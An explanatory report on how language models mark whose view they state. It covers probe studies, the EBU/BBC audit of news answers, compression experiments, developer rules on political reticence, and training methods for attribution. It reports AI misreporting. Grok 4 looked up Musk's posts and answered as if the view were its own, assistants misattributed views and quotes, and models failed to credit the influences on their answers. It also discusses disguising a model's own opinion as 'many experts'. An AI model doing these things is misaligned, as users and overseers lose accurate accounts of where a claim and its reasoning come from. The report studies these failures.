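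What a probe measures can change during a conversation, even if the probe was trained with labels. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) built such a probe for Google's Gemma 3 27B. They included examples in which the user had asked for the opposite of the real answer, so that the probe would not just track what the model was about to write. They then replayed a conversation in which a chatbot comes to claim spiritual powers. By the end, the probe scored false answers about that subject as more factual than true ones, although it still worked on basic science.

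When the script had two chatbots argue over whether they were conscious, the probe's readings on that question switched with the side the model was playing. A probe that seems to measure what a model holds true may therefore measure a view the model is only performing. A story about a civilisation inside the sun, clearly presented as fiction, had almost no effect on the readings.

### Text that a model reads and text that it writes

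A language model processes the text it reads and the text it writes in largely the same way, and some people argue that it therefore can't keep its own views apart from other people's. To write, the model predicts the next token from everything before it, adds one of the likely candidates and repeats. It applies the same computation to a user's question, a pasted article and its own earlier sentences. Markers in the text show whose turn it is, but they are also tokens, and a developer can insert a sentence into the assistant's turn that the model never wrote.

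Lampinen and colleagues replayed an older conversation about consciousness to Gemma, which had not written the chatbot's replies, and then held a similar conversation in which Gemma wrote its own. The probe's readings reversed in much the same way both times. They compared only one pair of conversations, but the result suggests that a model can take on a role without having written any of the lines.

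The conclusion doesn't follow, however, because the same computation can give different results for differently labelled text. In the consciousness argument, the probe's readings changed with the speaker. Steele and colleagues' models gave one colour for Anna's belief and another for reality, although both were in the same prompt. A passage's predictability could also give a model a clue about whether it wrote the passage, since it tends to write what it would predict.

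A person can often remember having said something, but a model has to work out who said what from the text in front of it. If a user pastes in an article without naming its author and then asks a question, the model can only guess from the wording whether the user agrees with the article. If the model mistakenly restated a claim made by landlords as fact in an earlier answer, the claim now appears in the assistant's turn, and the model can tell whose it was only if the rest of the conversation still shows it.

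## How do attributions get lost or misassigned in model answers?

AI assistants that answer questions about the news sometimes state a politician's opinion as fact, or credit it to the broadcaster that reported it. In a large international study from 2025, journalists found serious problems of this kind in 6% of answers. In experiments, models often drop signs of doubt when they shorten or reword a text. They may also drop the names of the people who hold a view, but researchers have tested this less directly.

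### What journalists found in news answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, carried out the study *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions. The questions came from audiences and ranged from "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" to how many countries would host the football World Cup. Journalists at the broadcasters rated 2,709 answers on several criteria as having no issues, some issues or significant issues.

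| Problem | Answers with significant issues | Range across broadcasters |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion and fact not clearly separated, or an opinion given to the wrong holder | 6% | 1–17% |
| Value judgements added to the broadcaster's content | 6% of the 2,221 answers that referred to such content | 2–15% |
| Inaccurate direct quotations | 12% of the 1,053 answers with quotations | 2–25% |
| Poor sourcing, such as a link that doesn't support the claim | 31% | 14–51% |

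The 6% in the first row is about 160 answers. It includes both lost and misassigned attributions, because the journalists rated them under one heading. The rate is probably higher for disputed subjects, since some of the 30 questions, such as where Elon Musk is from, leave little room for opinion. Sourcing aside, 40% of the answers about Orbán had a significant issue, compared with 14% of those about Musk's origins, but these figures also count factual errors and missing context.

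Each broadcaster rated only about 120 answers, so 1% is a single answer and 17% is about 20. The EBU tried to get the journalists to apply the scale consistently, but acknowledges that they probably still differed. The range therefore doesn't show that assistants confuse opinion and fact more often in some languages than in others.

The BBC had tested the same four assistants in December 2024. In that study, 12% of answers had significant problems separating opinion from fact, compared with 3% in the BBC's part of the new study. The first figure comes from 362 answers and the second from 237, and the method changed slightly between the two. Still, a drop that large suggests that developers can reduce the problem.

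Companies have since replaced the models behind these answers, but the EBU was still citing the October 2025 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Newer tests of related skills are more encouraging. Huo's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. Because that test used false stories rather than opinions, a chatbot can pass it and still present a politician's opinion as fact.

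*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to check whether a source article supported each sentence of a summary. This kind of check, like the standard test for citations, can miss lost attributions, because an opinion quoted in the article may count as support for a sentence that states it without attribution.

### Three errors in detail

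When Czech Radio asked what NATO does, Copilot answered that membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history". This was the opinion of the Czech politician Alexandr Vondra. Copilot linked to an interview with him but left out his name, so a reader would have had to open the link to find out whose view it was. Copilot also wrote that membership "is considered" an effective defence, which made one politician's view sound like general agreement.

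When Radio-Canada asked Copilot how Donald Trump calculated his tariffs, Copilot answered that the United States was charging tariffs equivalent to those of its trading partners, taking account of subsidies, taxes and restrictive regulations. This reads like a technical description, but it was the White House's account, and the Radio-Canada journalist noted that several economists had refuted it. Adding "The White House says" would have shown readers that the account came from the government defending the tariffs.

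The same question that led one assistant to state the government's defence as fact also produced a false attribution. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster RTBF that Trump's methods were often "simplistic, even flawed", and attributed this criticism to RTBF, which hadn't made it or used either word.

Gemini misattributed a view when the Swedish broadcaster SVT asked whether Orbán is a dictator. It first wrote that SVT and other sources reported widespread criticism of him. Later it wrote that "critics, including SVT and other news sources" argued that his reforms had undermined democratic institutions. Gemini thus presented SVT as holding a view it had only reported, which in Goffman's terms made SVT the view's principal.

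Gemini's summary then included SVT among commentators who "point out" that Orbán is dismantling liberal democracy. That verb presents the claim as true, so Gemini endorsed the criticism as well as misattributing it to SVT. The link after Gemini's sentence led to the Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington.

Such errors can harm the broadcaster as well as the reader. In separate BBC research that the EBU cites, 42% of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors.

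The broadcasters may have encouraged this kind of misattribution by including an instruction such as "Use SVT sources where possible" with each question. In 54% of its answers, Gemini used phrases such as "according to RTVE and other sources" with a link to a different organisation or no link to a specific page. The EBU suspects that Gemini was following the instruction in words only. But the instruction can't be the whole explanation, because the other three assistants received it too and none did this in more than 4% of answers.

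Every question included an instruction to use a particular broadcaster's sources, so the study can't show how often assistants misattribute views without it. People who don't give that instruction may see fewer answers that present the broadcaster as a critic. The instruction is a less plausible cause of the NATO and tariff errors, since a request to use a broadcaster's reports gives an assistant no reason to omit the people quoted in them.

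The assistants also got direct quotations wrong. Perplexity quoted the union leader Sharon Graham as saying that her members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions", but the BBC had reported her as saying they "can't afford to have savage pay cuts". Perplexity kept her meaning but presented a paraphrase as her exact words. ChatGPT accurately quoted a description of Ukraine's minerals deal as "balanced and fair", but attributed it to President Zelensky, although the cited article had correctly attributed it to his economy minister.

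### Do built-in citations help?

A tool that has to cite a document for each claim might be less likely to omit or misstate who made the claim. Hagar and colleagues' study of answers about TikTok offers some evidence on this. They used 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers. They asked five questions, from a broad one about the main arguments for a ban to a request for specific testimony with page numbers, and supplied 10, 100 or all 300 documents.

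Twelve of the 40 answers contained at least one unsupported statement. NotebookLM, a Google tool with built-in citations, made such errors in 2 of its 15 answers, or 13%. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini. (The paper is inconsistent about which of these two gave 10 answers and which gave 15, but the rate is the same either way.)

These numbers are too small to show that NotebookLM is more reliable. If all three tools were equally prone to error, a split this uneven between NotebookLM and the other two would arise by chance about 15% of the time. The tools also differed in more than their citations; for example, Gemini read all the documents at once, while ChatGPT and NotebookLM retrieved passages from them. To isolate the effect of citations, researchers would have to run the same model on the same documents, with and without citations.

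The error rates also don't show how often attribution disappeared. Hagar and colleagues describe examples of this loss, which they call "attribution drift", but don't count them, and their totals include other errors, such as invented descriptions of a document's intended audience. They found attribution drift both in tools that retrieve passages and in the one that reads everything at once, so neither method prevents it.

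The EBU's results suggest that good citations may do little to keep opinions apart from facts. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 15% for Copilot and Perplexity. Yet all four assistants had significant problems separating opinion from fact at rates between 6% and 8%. Copilot's answer about NATO, for example, linked to the right interview but left out the politician's name.

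### When a model borrows an opinion

A model can also make the reverse error and present someone else's view when a user asks for its own. In July 2025, soon after Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4, users noticed that the chatbot sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering disputed questions. The Associated Press reported that it did this when asked about the conflict in the Middle East, although the question didn't mention Musk. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the behaviour by asking Grok to say in one word which side it supported. Grok searched X, Musk's social network, for his posts on the subject and then answered "Israel".

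Grok displayed its searches, so a user who looked at them could see where it had searched for guidance. The one-word answer, "Israel", contained no sign of this, so someone who saw only the answer would have taken it as Grok's own view.

xAI explained that when a user asked "What do you think?", Grok reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion. Because it knew that xAI had made it, it then searched for what xAI or Musk had said, in order to align itself with the company. On this account, Grok treated a question about its own view as a question about its maker's. That resembles the theory that a company is the real speaker behind its chatbot, except that Musk's personal posts about a war aren't company policy.

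Willison's experiments fit xAI's explanation. When he asked whom "one" should support instead of whom Grok supported, Grok ran a different search that didn't mention Musk. The comparison was informal and included very few answers, but it suggests that asking for Grok's own view triggered the search that mentioned Musk. xAI responded by changing Grok's standing instructions, telling it not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

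### Does shortening a text remove the holder?

Several processes could explain why attributions disappear, and the best-tested is compression. A model that has to shorten a text may cut "Vondra said" and keep the claim that follows it. The sentence is still grammatical without those words and still seems to answer the question.

In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) tested how compression affects such qualifiers in the notes AI agents store for later use. Kwon wrote each of 60 claims in two forms that gave the same information about its source and certainty. One form put this information in a bracketed aside, such as "(unconfirmed)", and the other put it in labelled fields. Claude models then had to compress each note and seven unrelated ones into a total of 25 or 12 words. A model that hadn't seen the original notes judged whether the result stated the claim as fact, qualified it or left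 it out.

With the 25-word limit, Claude Haiku 4.5 turned 28% of the claims with bracketed asides into plain facts, kept a qualification for 21%, and left out the rest. When the notes had labelled fields, it turned 11% into plain facts and kept a qualification for 44%. Across both limits, labelled fields raised the share of claims that kept a qualification by about 15 percentage points for both Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

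Compression can strip a claim of its qualifications, and how many survive depends partly on how the writer records them. Kwon originally explained this by proposing that models treat an aside as phrasing and a label as content, but the results of follow-up tests were more complicated. Labels helped both models, writing the qualification as a full sentence helped only one, and making the aside longer helped neither.

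This is limited evidence about news answers, because 25 words for eight notes leaves little room for attributions like "Vondra said", while an assistant writing several paragraphs has space for them. Kwon's measure also combined source and certainty, so a note that kept "unconfirmed" but left out who made the claim could count as a success. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) reports a similar loss in summaries of Japanese YouTube videos, which tended to drop conversational hedges, but hedges express doubt and don't identify who holds a view.

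Repeated summarising may make the loss worse. In a small pilot, Kwon asked a model to restore missing qualifications to its notes before compressing them. It repaired eight of ten notes, but the repairs changed none of the final verdicts. The next compression removed all four repairs written as bracketed asides but kept three of the four written as labelled lines. News answers can also depend on a chain of summaries. Gemini told Radio France that a gesture by Musk was part of his appeals to white supremacists and other groups, citing a Wikipedia page. That page credited the claim to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled *Le Monde* article.

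### Merging sources and rewording claims

When an assistant combines several sources in one sentence, it needs a collective name for those whose views it reports. Gemini may have written "critics, including SVT and other news sources" because it grouped the people who criticised Orbán with the organisations that reported their criticism. The EBU's examples fit this explanation but can't test it, because a finished answer doesn't show how the model put it together.

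In Kwon's experiment, sources disagreed on seven of the 60 claims, and for these the labelled fields helped Haiku less than usual and Sonnet hardly at all. This is only weak evidence, but Kwon suggests that having a single source field forces the model to put two attributions back into one clause. A direct test would give a model the same opinions first in one article and then spread across several, and count how often it misattributes them.

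Models may also favour smooth, confident statements even when they don't need to save space. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers. Depending on the model, between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases expressed a different degree of certainty from the original. Across the study's rewriting tasks, most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to increase a claim's certainty as to reduce it.

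The changes were more common when the models rewrote the sentences as if for the *New York Times*. About 75% of the versions by Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Gemini 3.1 model differed in certainty from the original. These two models often used openings such as "Scientists have" and stronger verbs such as "discovered". A model that writes "Scientists have discovered" attributes the claim to scientists but also endorses it, and so can present a tentative finding as fact.

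A language model's ratings of these differences in certainty matched the average human judgement better than a typical individual's did, though people often disagreed with each other. The experiment supports this explanation of attribution loss only indirectly, because it measured certainty and not whether the model kept each view attributed to the right holder.

It also doesn't show where the tendency comes from. Models may have learned it from journalism. Belem and colleagues cite research suggesting that the media overstate about 30% of scientific findings. Compression could again be part of the cause, because a sentence without its hedges is shorter. Asking the models to preserve certainty reduced the changes but didn't eliminate them.

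Another possible cause is that common ways of scoring summaries barely penalise attribution errors. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) tested two standard scores, ROUGE-2 and BERTScore, on summaries of a short invented debate. Both scores fell more when a summary paraphrased than when it left out a speaker or named the wrong one. ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of neighbouring words that a summary shares with a reference text, so replacing one speaker's name with another's affects only a few pairs, while an accurate paraphrase can change most of them. A developer who relied on these scores to choose between models could pick one that writes fluent summaries but mixes up the speakers. This test doesn't show whether that has happened with the assistants people use.

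## When should a model attribute a view, and when should it speak for itself?

OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to attribute opinions on disputed political questions to other people and to state well-supported facts plainly. They also let users ask for one side of an argument. Their rules are less clear about what a model should do when asked for its own opinion, and people disagree about whether withholding one is fair or evasive.

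### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025), ChatGPT should be objective by default, especially where political or cultural viewpoints compete, and should help users explore several perspectives instead of giving a single answer. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version on 29 October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that under this version the model can take a side when asked, but should otherwise approach questions objectively. "Take a side" could mean arguing a case on request, which is a performed view, or giving the model's own verdict, which is an endorsed one.

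The February 2025 version contained more detailed guidance. The model was supposed to present each significant view in terms that its supporters would recognise and endorse, and to give it attention in proportion to its support. On moral questions, the model was generally supposed to describe laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance, but to identify violations of fundamental human rights clearly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the current version similar to the previous one in philosophy and practice, so much of this guidance has probably survived.

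Users can override objectivity, but only with an explicit instruction. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that requiring the user to ask for a different stance keeps the change visible. OpenAI also promises never to use standing instructions to deliberately compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The promise does not cover products that other companies build on its models.

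OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists five forms of bias. One is presenting political opinions as the model's own instead of as other people's views. Another is covering only one side when several are legitimate, unless the user requested that. The first has no exception for user requests, so a strict grader could penalise a model for giving its opinion when asked "What do you think?" It could also encourage models to present their own views as other people's. A model biased towards rent caps could write "Many experts support caps" without stating an opinion as its own, though this might still count as one-sided coverage.

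*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reprints Anthropic's standing instructions on this subject for its model Claude Opus 4.7. Under these instructions, Claude should be cautious about sharing personal opinions on political topics "where debate is ongoing". It need not deny having opinions, but it can decline to share them, as a person might at work. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic also instructs Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, use neutral terms, and be able to pass the "Ideological Turing Test", which means stating a view so well that the statement could come from someone who holds it. For example, a landlords' association should recognise Claude's account of the case against rent caps as its own.

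Declining to share an opinion, for example by saying "I'd rather not take a side", is more honest than the stock phrase "I don't have personal opinions", which is common in the dialogues used to train assistants. The stock phrase is misleading if the model gives the same verdict on caps however users phrase the question. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) defines a similar value, political reticence, that also holds "under hypothetical pressure", such as when a user writes "But if you had to vote?"

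Both companies may have political reasons for these rules. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) mentions a July 2025 executive order meant to keep "woke" AI out of the US government. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* says the order is likely linked to Anthropic's work on neutrality, though Anthropic does not mention a link. Such a motive would not make the rules wrong, but it would be a reason to check whether a company's idea of neutral wording changes when a new government takes office.

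Other developers have published rules too. Google has said that its Gemini app should give a range of views when asked for an opinion if the user hasn't shared their own. Microsoft published Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* in September 2026, and xAI, as described above, told Grok not to base its answers on Elon Musk's stated beliefs. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies have little independent guidance on writing such documents.

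### Wikipedia's rules as a precedent

Wikipedia's editors have dealt with the same problem for more than twenty years. Under their neutrality policy, an article should attribute opinions to the people who hold them and should not state seriously contested claims as fact. If reliable sources agree on a claim and nobody seriously disputes it, the article should state it as fact, without "according to". Editors give each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. A separate guideline discourages phrases such as "some people say", which Wikipedians call weasel words.

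The table applies these rules to three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. The answers are invented.

| Question | Answer that follows the rules | Answer that breaks them |
|---|---|---|
| Are people warming the planet? | "Yes, mainly by burning fossil fuels." | "Many scientists believe so." |
| Would a rent cap shrink the supply of homes to let in our city? | "Many economists expect it to. The tenants' unions expect little change if new buildings are exempt." | "Yes." |
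| Is it wrong to evict a tenant who pays the rent on time? | "The tenants' unions say so, because people need secure homes. The landlords' association says owners may take a home back when the lease ends." | "Yes, it's wrong." |

The first question is empirical, and the evidence has settled it, so the model should answer in its own voice. "Many scientists believe so" is true, but a reader could conclude that many others don't. The model can still cite its sources, because a citation points readers to the evidence without presenting the claim as somebody's opinion.

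The second question is also empirical, but informed people disagree about the answer, though parts of it may be settled. If a city introduced a cap in 2015 and the number of homes to let fell by a tenth, the model can state the fall as a fact. If researchers dispute whether the cap caused the fall, the model should attribute that claim. It should also attribute any forecast for the user's own city. The model therefore has to decide sentence by sentence rather than once for the whole topic.

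People who agree on every fact about an eviction can still disagree about whether it was wrong, so no measurement would settle that question. The model should attribute the moral judgments and give the reasons behind them, but it can often say directly whether the eviction was legal.

Wikipedia applies its rule on opinions even where nearly everyone agrees. Its policy gives the example that an article should not state that genocide is evil, but may report that a named person called it evil. OpenAI's guidance of February 2025 was less strict, instructing the model to identify violations of fundamental human rights clearly. A chatbot has a reason to depart from Wikipedia's rule here. An encyclopedia article on genocide can leave the judgment to its readers, but if someone asks a chatbot whether genocide is wrong, replying "Opinions differ" would imply that the question is open.

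The comparison has limits, because Wikipedia articles are not written in the first person and nobody asks them for advice. A model can use Wikipedia's rules to decide when to attribute a claim, but not to answer "What would you do?" Wikipedia's editors also argue about wording on pages where anyone can read the dispute and join in, whereas a model decides in seconds what counts as settled and the user sees only the result.

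### The dispute over reticence

One argument for reticence is that a popular chatbot could give the same verdict on rent caps to millions of people, while a columnist who supports them competes with columnists who oppose them. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, one openly persuasive conversation changed many people's minds, so a developer whose model volunteered such arguments could shift an election.

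People who favour plain speaking can reply that a model also influences users when it only reports views, because it selects and orders them. Users may find this influence harder to notice than an opinion that begins with "I think". The chatbot in the experiment was also meant to persuade, and one sentence of opinion given at the user's request would probably have much less effect. The argument from scale is therefore a stronger reason for models not to campaign than for them never to give an opinion when asked.

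A second argument is that nobody gave AI companies a mandate to settle political questions. One reason OpenAI gives for its system of ranked instructions is that training models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level." A model that told everyone which housing policy is right would raise a similar worry.

Reticence doesn't fully remove this problem, because someone still has to decide which questions are open, which views are significant and which words are neutral. OpenAI accepts in the same post that deciding what is "helpful and safe" involves value judgments. A company that tells its model to report views on rent caps still makes some of these judgments for its users, but it lets them decide which view to accept.

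Supporters of reticence also argue that stating a view can lose users' trust. The studies of perceived slant and shared opinions suggest that a model that openly opposed rent caps might lose the trust of many tenants, including those who only wanted help with a lease. But if the model does lean one way, hiding this gains it trust it hasn't earned. Tenants who know that a model opposes caps can allow for that when they read its summary of the evidence.

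This is also the main complaint against disguised endorsements such as "Some say the city should build first". Defenders of reticence can accept this complaint, because a model can be reticent without such phrases. It can say openly that it won't take a side, and then name the people who do.

An open refusal can still leave someone without the recommendation they need. In an example from the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a user asks, "should I buy Acme stock?" In the approved answer, the model says it can't give direct financial advice, notes that index funds suit most people better, and offers to look up analysts' reports and set out the case for and against. That is more helpful to an investor who has time to read than to one who wants to know what to do. A model can often help by making its advice conditional: "If you mainly want to avoid losing money, a single company's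 shares are a poor choice." This commits the model to a claim about shares and lets the user choose the goal.

Another objection to reticence is that it can spread from opinions to facts. The first Model Spec, from 2024, included an exchange with a user who thought the Earth was flat. In the approved reply, the model presented the Earth's roundness as the general consensus among scientists. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* addresses this danger by pairing reticence with a rule that the model should present politically sensitive facts accurately, without "false equivalence" between well-supported and poorly supported claims.

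Experts are sometimes wrong, but it would be more useful for a model to describe the evidence for a settled claim and how strong it is than to attribute the claim to experts. Attribution can keep a sentence true when the experts are mistaken. When doctors felt sure that stress caused ulcers, "Doctors believe that stress causes ulcers" would have been true even though the plain claim was false. But a model can't predict which settled claims will turn out to be mistaken. If it attributed every claim that might, "experts say" would appear in nearly every sentence, and readers could no longer use it to tell which claims people dispute.

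The arguments for reticence mostly concern values and open questions, while the complaint about false balance concerns facts, so a model can respect both. Neither settles what a model should do when a user directly asks for its view on a disputed policy. If the policy is about housing, the model could honestly answer "I'd build first, though people who put today's tenants first may disagree" or "I'd rather not take a side". Answering "Many experts would build first" would be dishonest if it disguised the model's own view.

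### When a user asks for one side

A user who asks for a speech in favour of caps wants the model to perform a view. Anthropic's instructions tell Claude Opus 4.7 to treat a request to defend a position as a request for the best case its defenders would make, even if Claude strongly disagrees with the position. Under these instructions, Claude should refuse only if the position is very extreme, such as one that advocates endangering children. Anthropic's published instructions for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, also told it to present such text as the case others would make, and to end with opposing perspectives or disputes about the facts.

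When the user has plainly asked for advocacy, the context is enough to show that the model isn't speaking for itself. Someone who types "Write a two-minute speech for the tenants' rally" knows why the result is one-sided, and a disclaimer in the middle would ruin the speech. The model can put "Here is the speech you asked for" above the text and a note about any doubtful facts below it. The note matters more, since the user may not know that a figure in the speech is poorly supported.

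A model needs to attribute a view when the user could be asking either for one side's arguments or for the model's own assessment. One question OpenAI used to test for bias is "What are the biggest costs of an open US border with Mexico?" The user may want the critics' arguments, or may want to know what the costs would be. A list without attribution would read as the model's own assessment. The model could instead begin with "Critics of open borders point to these costs" and then say which of them the evidence supports.

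A model should also make clear when it stops playing a role. If it writes a speech on behalf of tenants and the user then asks "So is that true?", the model should answer in its own voice. It could write "The evidence is weaker than I made it sound in the speech", which tells the user that the earlier confidence was part of the role.

Labels around a text disappear when someone copies only the text. This does little harm if a user who asked for a speech delivers it at a rally, because the user adopts the words and becomes their principal in Goffman's sense. It does more harm if the user posts the speech under the heading "Even ChatGPT supports rent caps", because readers who never saw the request would think the model endorsed the view it was asked to express.

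A model can reduce this risk by putting attribution inside any text that explains a view. "Supporters of caps say that tenants need security" still shows whose view it is after someone pastes it into an email. A speech can't include such a phrase in every line, but a title such as "Speech for the tenants' rally" might be copied along with it. Neither method would be fully effective. The students in Jones and Harris's experiments still inferred a debater's views from his speech even when they knew that someone else had chosen his side.

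Sometimes a company asks for a one-sided answer without the user knowing. A landlords' association could build a chatbot on another developer's model and instruct it to argue against rent caps. Under the October 2025 Model Spec, a model must not quietly follow such instructions in a way that would mislead the user, unless the company has marked them as confidential. That exception is large, because a company that wants to persuade people covertly has a strong reason to mark its instructions confidential. A notice such as "The landlords' association runs this assistant" would let users know whose case they are reading without revealing the instructions.

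### Does attribution remove responsibility?

Someone who reports a view usually has to show only that its holder expressed it. Defamation law is stricter, because it treats repeating a libel as publishing it afresh. Suppose a newspaper prints "A neighbour says that Mr Hale steals his tenants' deposits". If Hale sues, the newspaper has to prove that he steals deposits, not just that the neighbour said so, or rely on another defence. In the English case *Lewis v Daily Telegraph* (1964), Lord Devlin said that a publisher can't escape liability by putting a libel behind a prefix such as "I have been told that". American courts follow the same general rule.

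The rule exists because the words harm Hale with or without an attribution. Without the rule, anyone could safely spread a lie by adding "people say".

The law makes exceptions where the public needs to know what others have said. Newspapers can usually publish fair and accurate reports of court hearings, including accusations that turn out to be false. Since 2013, English law has also protected accurate and impartial accounts of a dispute to which the person suing was a party, if publication is in the public interest. Attribution matters in these cases because the publisher must report the accusation accurately and, in an account of a dispute, must not take a side.

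A chatbot can get the attribution wrong. ChatGPT once told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Mark Walters, an American radio host, of embezzling money, but the real lawsuit didn't mention him. Walters sued OpenAI, and in 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for the company, partly on the grounds that a reader in the journalist's position, who had seen warnings about errors, would not have taken the output as fact. Another reader might have believed it, and attributing the accusation to a lawsuit probably made it more believable, since it suggested that someone had been willing to make it in court.

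The libel rule doesn't apply to "Landlords say that caps shrink supply", because that sentence damages nobody's reputation. But the reasoning behind the rule still applies to some other reports. If a user asks how to treat an infected wound and the model answers "Some people say garlic cures it", the user may try garlic and delay seeing a doctor. The report is accurate, but the model has also offered it as an answer to a request for help. It should add that garlic is no substitute for medical treatment.

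OpenAI applies similar reasoning to disclaimers. In an example from the October 2025 Model Spec, a user who wants to build a bomb asks for the volume of a sphere so they can buy enough explosives. In one of the answers that OpenAI marks as a violation, the model says it can't help with making a bomb, then gives the calculation "if you're just asking for the volume". The disclaimer doesn't change what the user learns. Likewise, "critics say" doesn't excuse a model that repeats a false accusation against a landlord. Before repeating an accusation, the model should check whether it is true as well as whether critics made it.

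## How can a model be trained to mark whose view it is giving?

Developers can instruct a model to mark whose view it is giving, fine-tune it on answers that do so correctly, reward it for correct attribution, or label the sources of the text it learns from. Researchers have tested all four methods on related tasks, such as citing documents. A proposed method called stance tagging would train a model to label both who holds a view and whether the model endorses it, but no published system appears to have learned to do this.

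### Instructions

The simplest method is to put the rules in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. This requires no training data and doesn't change the model. Under Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), Claude should state settled facts and broad consensus plainly, but give no verdict of its own on contested matters. If a user asks for a critique of a politician's position, Claude should give the arguments its real critics make. It may also decline to give a one-word answer to a contested question.

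Developers can change a model's instructions within days, as xAI did to stop Grok looking up Elon Musk's opinions. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* quotes the new instruction, which required responses to "stem from your independent analysis". xAI's statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), says Grok also searched the web when users asked for its surname, and found a meme that called it "MechaHitler". An instruction can stop such searches, but it doesn't give the model a stable opinion to report.

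Instructions may also change how often a model credits a source without making it more accurate. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, told models to name any information that had changed their answer. Depending on the set of questions, Qwen3-14B then credited the user's suggestion in 78% to 97% of the cases where the suggestion had changed the answer, but also in 44% to 46% of the cases where it had made no difference. Instructions work better when the model already has the ability and only needs a reminder, as with the explanation of use and mention that Gligorić and colleagues added to their prompts.

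### Fine-tuning on correctly attributed answers

To teach attribution by supervised fine-tuning, developers would need examples that each contain a question, some sources, and an answer that correctly says who holds each view. The hard part is making sure thousands of these answers are correct.

Another model could label the sentences, but existing labelling schemes would need some changes. The scheme in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* sorts sentences into the author's own stance, filler, and a third class that covers both plain facts and reports of other people's views. "Caps shrink supply" and "Landlords say that caps shrink supply" would get the same label. A developer would have to split the third class to catch attribution loss.

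Models have also been poor at identifying who holds a view. *Zero-Shot Belief* tested models from early 2025 on FactBank, where an answer counted only if it matched the event, holder and commitment exactly. The best score was 78.9 out of 100 for the writer's own commitments but 25.3 for the beliefs of people mentioned in the text. The most common error was naming the wrong holder, often the writer. Newer models probably do better, but a developer who trained a model on such labels without checking them would teach it to misattribute views.

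In *GenProve*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to follow each sentence of an answer with a tag that identifies the supporting sentences in the source documents and classifies their use as quotation, compression (summarising) or inference. GPT-4o proposed the tags for the training examples, three annotators screened them, and three experts then checked them against the sources. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 12,540 of these examples raised the accuracy of its tags from 32.5 to 50.5 out of 100. GPT-5, without this training, scored 17.9.

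These tags describe how a sentence uses its source, not whether the model agrees with the source. The "quotation" tag includes close paraphrase, so it would be correct even if a model copied "Caps fail" from Ruiz's article without naming Ruiz.

### Labels from the model's own behaviour

Zhou and colleagues found a way to make training labels without human annotators. They taught models to disclose when outside information had changed an answer. Suppose a user asks how many houses there are in a game of Monopoly and suggests 32. If the model would have said 32 anyway, the suggestion made no difference. The researchers checked this with a removal test and built the training examples from the results:

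1. The model answers the question with the suggestion present. It ends with a line that begins "RELIED ON" and names any information the answer depends on, or says "none".
2. The model answers the same question four times without the suggestion.
3. The suggestion counts as influential if the model gave the suggested answer in step 1 but at most once in step 2. It counts as non-influential if the model didn't give that answer in step 1, or gave it at least three times in step 2. The researchers discard the remaining cases.
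4. They rewrite the last line of the answer from step 1 to match the result, leave the rest unchanged, and fine-tune the model on it.

The examples covered users' suggestions, retrieved passages, search results and answers from another AI. Qwen3-8B was trained on about 27,500 of these examples. The table shows how it then handled users' suggestions on new questions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of influential suggestions that the model credits and the share of non-influential ones that it doesn't credit. A model that always writes "none" scores 0.50.

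| Method | Balanced accuracy | Influential suggestions not credited | Non-influential suggestions credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.49 | 100% | 1% |
| Instruction to credit only what changed the answer | 0.51 | 96% | 3% |
| Training to admit the influence in the reasoning | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Same training format, with labels shuffled | 0.50 | 78% | 22% |
| Training on removal-test labels | 0.86 | 14% | 14% |

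The model trained to admit influence in its reasoning learned something, since its reasoning scored 0.74, but the admissions didn't carry over to its final answers, which are what users see. On a larger set of questions, the three main models trained on removal-test labels scored 0.79 to 0.81, while eleven leading models without this training scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Claude Opus 5.5 credited a suggestion that had changed its answer in only 10% of cases.

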